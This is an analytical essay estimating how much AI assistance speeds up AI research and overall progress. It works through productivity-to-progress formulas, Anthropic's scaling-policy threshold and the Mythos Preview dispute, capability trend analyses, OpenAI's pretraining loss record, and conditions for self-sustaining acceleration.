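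These mathematical results are much weaker evidence that AI can choose which compute-heavy experiments to run. People had picked the problems, which were famous because mathematicians already knew they mattered. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. And a computer can check a formal proof step by step, so a wrong idea wastes only the computing spent on it and doesn't mislead anyone for long. A lab can't use a proof checker to find out whether a change that helps a small model will also help one a thousand times larger. AI might eventually answer some of these questions from theory, which would save a great deal of compute, but mathematical talent alone doesn't guarantee that.

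The difference also affects how easily labs can train judgment. A model can practice mathematics against a checker, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that reliable answers are hard to get for research decisions. They suggest asking AI to predict the results of experiments before the experiments are run. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already match or nearly match the best researchers in everything else. If it didn't, their median estimate was that people would need another four years to close the gap without AI's help.

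Labs could test a model's judgment about expensive experiments more directly by giving it last year's proposals and compute budget, without the results, and comparing its choices with the staff's. The comparison would be incomplete, because nobody knows what the rejected experiments would have found. A lab could fix this by setting aside a small part of its compute for experiments that the model chose but the staff rejected.

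## From faster research to faster AI progress

Making researchers more productive speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from software, and a shortage of compute for experiments limits even that. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt gave a short calculation for Redwood Research that accounts for both limits and converts a gain in researcher productivity into a speed-up of overall AI progress.

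### Greenblatt's conversion

The first step gives the speed of software progress:

speed of software progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of what the lab would otherwise have. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a lab whose staff worked X times as fast, with X times the compute, would improve its software X times as fast. He means the speed at that moment, before the remaining improvements get harder to find. If AI speeds up the staff and compute stays the same, the compute term is 1 and drops out.

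The second step adds the contribution of larger training runs, which faster researchers don't change. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of progress to software, so

speed of overall progress = 2/3 × speed of software progress + 1/3

With a researcher uplift of 4, software progress is 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3.

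The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the first one, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on researcher uplift | Overall speed at an uplift of 1.6 | At 2.5 | At 4 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
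| 0.7 | 1.26 | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

An uplift between 1.6 and 2.5 best fits the evidence from the spring of 2026. If the middle row is right, AI was probably making overall progress at Anthropic 20% to 44% faster than it would have been without AI. Labs' spending suggests an exponent of about one third, close to the one in the top row. But spending probably understates the value of faster staff, so the true exponent is probably between those in the first two rows.

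The two-thirds share for software may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. For pretraining alone, the estimates range from a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale to a factor of 3, and two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5 and 10. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. These gains multiply, so their logarithms give each one's share of progress. If algorithms improve threefold and training compute grows 4.5-fold, software's share is

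ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 42%

Even if algorithms improve tenfold a year, software's share of overall progress is only 60%. With a share of 42%, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 9. However, there is little public data on training compute since 2024. If its growth has slowed, software now accounts for a larger share.

Nearly free engineering would make software progress roughly 3 times as fast. By the same conversion, overall progress would be about 2.3 times as fast using Greenblatt's figure for software's share of progress, and about 1.8 times as fast using a share of 42%.

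### Anthropic's threshold

Kwa uses only the first step of the conversion and concludes that doubling the speed of software progress takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate from merged code, an uplift of 2.83, would make software progress 1.77 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The difference between doubling software progress and doubling overall progress matters for a safety rule at Anthropic.

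Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires the company to determine whether its models can automate research and development. A model meets the policy's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, and wants the threshold to apply early in that loop. Faster progress from extra staff or chips therefore doesn't count.

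Anthropic hasn't made it clear which kind of progress has to double. The policy refers to the pace of AI progress, but the system card for Mythos Preview also describes the threshold as two years of AI research and development progress in one. Under Greenblatt's formula, the threshold is an uplift of 5.3 on the first reading and perhaps as low as 3.5 on the second. Kwa, who takes the second reading, thought in July 2026 that Anthropic could reach the threshold within about a year, and that this would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

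Kwa also points out that a lot could happen before Anthropic reached the threshold. Suppose that over two years its experiment compute grew eightfold and its researcher uplift rose to 3.52. Total research effort would be 3.52^0.55 × 8^0.45 = 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of 2. Progress might not be five times as fast, because improvements would have become harder to find. Still, the lab would be changing very quickly by the time the safety rule first applied.

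### The dispute over a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but it estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because testing promising ideas at larger scales also takes compute. It said that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold.

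Greenblatt is very skeptical of this. In his formula, an uplift of 40 makes overall progress more than 5 times as fast. In the AI Futures Project's model, as he understands it, an uplift of about 8 is enough for a doubling. He would accept the statement if Anthropic only meant that the average answer to its staff survey might have to reach 40, since he thinks the survey mostly captures people's impressions. But if Anthropic has its own model of how uplift affects progress and uses it to make decisions, he wants the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

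Anthropic didn't publish the elasticity behind its estimate, but we can infer it from the uplift of 40. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, an uplift of 40 doubles overall progress when the elasticity (the exponent on uplift) is 0.25, which is lower than even Greenblatt's low alternative.

That exponent is easier to defend than it looks because it doesn't have to hold for small gains. If labor and compute are complements, each further increase in uplift adds less. Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds, as labs' spending suggests, and ρ in the CES function is −0.2. An uplift of 40 then makes software progress 2.6 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast, which almost exactly matches Anthropic's figure. An uplift of 4 makes overall progress 1.35 times as fast. Both assumptions are within the range that informed people defend, so the dispute is about how well labor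 can replace compute, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic's estimate is still not a good basis for a safety decision. If its staff became 5 times as fast and Greenblatt were right, AI would be close to doubling the pace of progress while Anthropic's model showed a large margin. Anthropic could reduce this risk by stating the elasticity it uses and checking whether its conclusion holds at higher values.

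Greenblatt says a true fourfold uplift would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can take over a lab's coding from 4 years to about 1.3. Most of this change would come from learning that the models were already much more capable than he thought, and only a small part from faster progress.

In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the judgment is mainly about whether AI could replace the staff, not how much faster it makes them.

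Estimates based on METR's October assessment are higher. Cotra inferred that AI had multiplied Anthropic's research labor by 4 to 9. If that is as useful as having staff work 4 to 9 times faster, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.8 to 2.6, so Anthropic could already have passed the threshold. The speed-up would be lower if, as Tadepalli argues, AI accounts for less than half of the company's acceleration.

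### Have capabilities accelerated?

If AI greatly sped up progress, the abilities of new models should eventually improve faster too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for such an acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete half of the time; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, an index of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked which best predicted the results of later models.

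Three of the four measures accelerated. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved 2 to 3 times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs haven't focused their training on such conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer, so labs can train models by trial and error. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated.

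This acceleration began in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much of a lab's engineering. A new training method seems to have been enough to at least double the rate of improvement. A similar acceleration in 2026 therefore can't by itself show that AI has started to speed up research.

### The steeper trend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own version of the index to check whether its models were improving faster. This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, and tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the point where the lines meet. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first.

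The range is wide because only a few models advanced the frontier and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also found that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the model's score. But even the bottom of the range is close to a doubling, so the company had to explain why it didn't consider the threshold met.

Anthropic's main argument was that it knew where the gains had come from. It interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the key advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. This is the most direct evidence available, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, though it gave some outside reviewers more information. The interviews also don't show whether AI had saved those researchers time on other work, which could have led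 them to the advances sooner.

Anthropic also argued that the steeper trend reflected help from older models, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview itself could do. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. He is right, but his argument matters little if the interviews are accurate and AI caused hardly any of the change.

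The size of the jump supports Anthropic's explanation. Todd reports that, on Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to be about 12 times as productive for overall progress to be 3 times as fast. The researchers who built Mythos Preview had models no better than Opus 4.6, which made them twice as productive, according to the staff's median estimate. That would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

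Todd finds two other explanations more plausible. A single model may be above the trend by chance, or because Anthropic was catching up after a weaker period. Anthropic may also have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Such a jump brings future progress forward, but a lab can't repeat it every two months.

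Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends on the comparison. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on the industry-wide trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that this estimate uses the same data as Anthropic's and changes only the scale, so the model can be well above Anthropic's earlier trend and still close to the industry's.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that the pseudonymous writer still adds to, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. When the trend for the best models became about twice as steep in 2024, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models improved at their old rate until late 2025, and then their trend also became about twice as steep. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once. The second speed-up may have had the same cause as the first, large-scale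 training of reasoning models, which would have reached Anthropic later.

If AI had itself greatly sped up progress, we might expect Anthropic to have gained much more than OpenAI did from better training alone. The data are sparse, though, and two changes of similar size can have different causes.

The trend since Mythos Preview is more relevant, because Anthropic has had the model's help with its later models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep fit them well. If AI had contributed nothing before Mythos and explained the entire change in slope afterwards, Greenblatt's formula would imply an uplift of about 3.4. That figure is roughly an upper limit for this change in slope, because Anthropic was also getting more compute. dprkay also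 fitted the trend by eye to a small number of models.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a very different record of its progress, based on its language models' loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. In remarks quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he wants developers to use the measure for shared safety standards and thought this was urgent enough to let competitors see where OpenAI stands.

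The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the starting assumption should be that this happened because OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, which is a simpler explanation than a sevenfold acceleration of research, though the timing also fits the arrival of much better coding agents. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. The company could now apply all of that research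 at once and use the much larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime.

For example, suppose a lab's researchers find improvements worth one unit a year. For two years the lab can't get a new pretraining run to work, so its models stay the same. Over the next six months it releases models that use all the improvements found since the trouble began, worth 2.5 units. A graph of the lab's released models would show no progress for two years and then six months of progress at 5 units a year, although the researchers found improvements at the same rate throughout.

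OpenAI could test gw's explanation by publishing the compute used for each of the 13 models. If the models since February used far more compute, scale would partly explain the steeper line. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects AI to help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. That may mean he doesn't think AI caused most of the improvement in 2026.

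Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

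The opposite seems to have happened in 2026. On December 5 METR offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss breaks with its earlier trend while two capability indices, ECI and METR's own MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggests models differ in how well they use additional output, which the indices reflect and loss doesn't. For now, one measure has changed sevenfold and the others show no clear change, which is a good reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as the speed of AI progress.

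*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If tests run out of hard enough problems, a capability index could miss a real acceleration.

### Why the slope doesn't reveal the cause

In Greenblatt's formula, a lab's overall progress could double with an uplift of 5.3 and the usual experiment compute, an uplift of 2.5 and 2.5 times the usual compute, or an uplift of 1, meaning no help from AI, and 7.7 times the usual compute. A graph of capabilities would look the same in all three cases, even though AI accounts for all of the doubling in the first, part of it in the second, and none of it in the third.

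New training methods, a larger staff and delayed releases could also explain a change in the capabilities trend. Anthropic therefore uses the trend mainly to rule out a dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which is unlikely if capabilities aren't improving any faster. Finding the cause of a speedup requires records of compute and staff, and evidence of what the researchers did.

Even ruling out an acceleration requires care. A model's capabilities reflect research the lab did months earlier, with the help of older models. Progress might also have slowed without AI, because improvements get harder to find, so a steady trend could hide a substantial contribution from AI. The record so far is compatible with AI making overall progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, but it provides little evidence for this, because a speed-up of that size would be hard to see in a handful of model releases.

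### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback from better models to faster research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they compare models' ECI scores with their training compute and find that 1% more compute is worth about 0.065 points. They assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about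 15% more research effort for each additional point.

At that level, each improvement in the model leads to another of the same size. A model that is one point better raises research effort by 15%. This eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient than they would have been, which makes the next model one point better. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

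Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. If that uplift is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point multiplies it by 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, an increase of about 9%.

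Feedback can still matter when the figure is below the threshold. At 9%, each one-point improvement eventually leads to another 0.56 points, which lead to another 0.32, and so on. These gains shrink toward zero, and the total, including the original point, is about 2.3 points.

The 9% is probably too high. It relies on the staff's fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider very likely an overestimate, and which was for Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the one in the comparison. It also treats an uplift for researchers as an equal gain in research effort, which depends on compute as well. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 4 raises research effort only 2.14-fold, or about 5% a point. An uplift of 2 gives 2.4% a point.

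But the threshold could also be too high. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, and both estimates for the whole training process are higher than that. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, and the 5% estimate would be not far below it.

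The true threshold could also be higher. If algorithms improve only 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for pretraining at frontier scale, the threshold rises to about 18%. OpenAI's use of research compute for coding agents recently grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, without an equal improvement in algorithms, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. If the benefits of better algorithms appear mostly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a lab that stopped adding training compute would gain less from them than the calculation assumes.

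An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the entire fourfold uplift came in the last four points. Even with the 0.55 exponent, research effort would have risen by 21% per point over those four, well above the threshold. There is no evidence that the change was this sudden, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimates are too rough to show how close labs are to such an acceleration.

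If labs did cross the threshold, the acceleration might still be short. Abundant engineering labor helps most with improvements that are easy to test, such as faster code for the chips, and some of those have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Amdahl's law also limits gains in the algorithms themselves, not only in the work of writing them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training needs two processes that each use compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If each takes half of the compute and AI makes that one ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can't raise this above 2.

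### How a 2025 forecast has held up

In September 2025, Greenblatt forecast the effect of AI that could complete about half of the engineering tasks that take an AI company's staff a full working day. He thought it would make engineering about twice as fast. Overall AI progress would be 1.2 times as fast on generous assumptions, and 1.15 times as fast in his central estimate. He expected such AI in early 2027 or somewhat later, and thought there was a 15% chance that it would more than double the speed of overall progress.

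In *My picture of the present in AI*, he later guessed that by the start of April 2026 AI had made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He thought Anthropic's best internal model then matched a typical engineer there on tasks of about five hours. By these estimates, progress had already sped up about as much as he had predicted for more capable AI.

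His forecast included a simple curve for the path from 2025 to a superhuman coder five years later:

engineering speed-up = 1 + 0.2 × 300^(years/5)

This curve gives 1.4 for April 2026, about 0.6 years after the forecast. After Mythos Preview was announced that month, Greenblatt estimated 1.75, which the curve doesn't reach until about November, so on this measure events were roughly half a year ahead of his forecast. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these numbers. His more important prediction was that a large change in engineering would have only a modest effect on overall progress, and it fits his later estimates well.

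But those estimates are a weak test, because the same person made the forecast and judged the result, partly with the same reasoning about how engineering affects progress. Someone who disagrees with his exponents would score him differently. Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate of a twofold engineering speed-up is somewhat more independent, and it also matches the forecast. The estimate of 4 to 9 times the research labor, if correct, would mean an overall speed-up of 1.8 to 2.6, far above the forecast of 1.2. Most of that range is in the outcome Greenblatt gave only a 15% chance.

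Other forecasters were also cautious. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. With Greenblatt's exponents, AI alone could cause that acceleration only if researcher uplift reached about 12.
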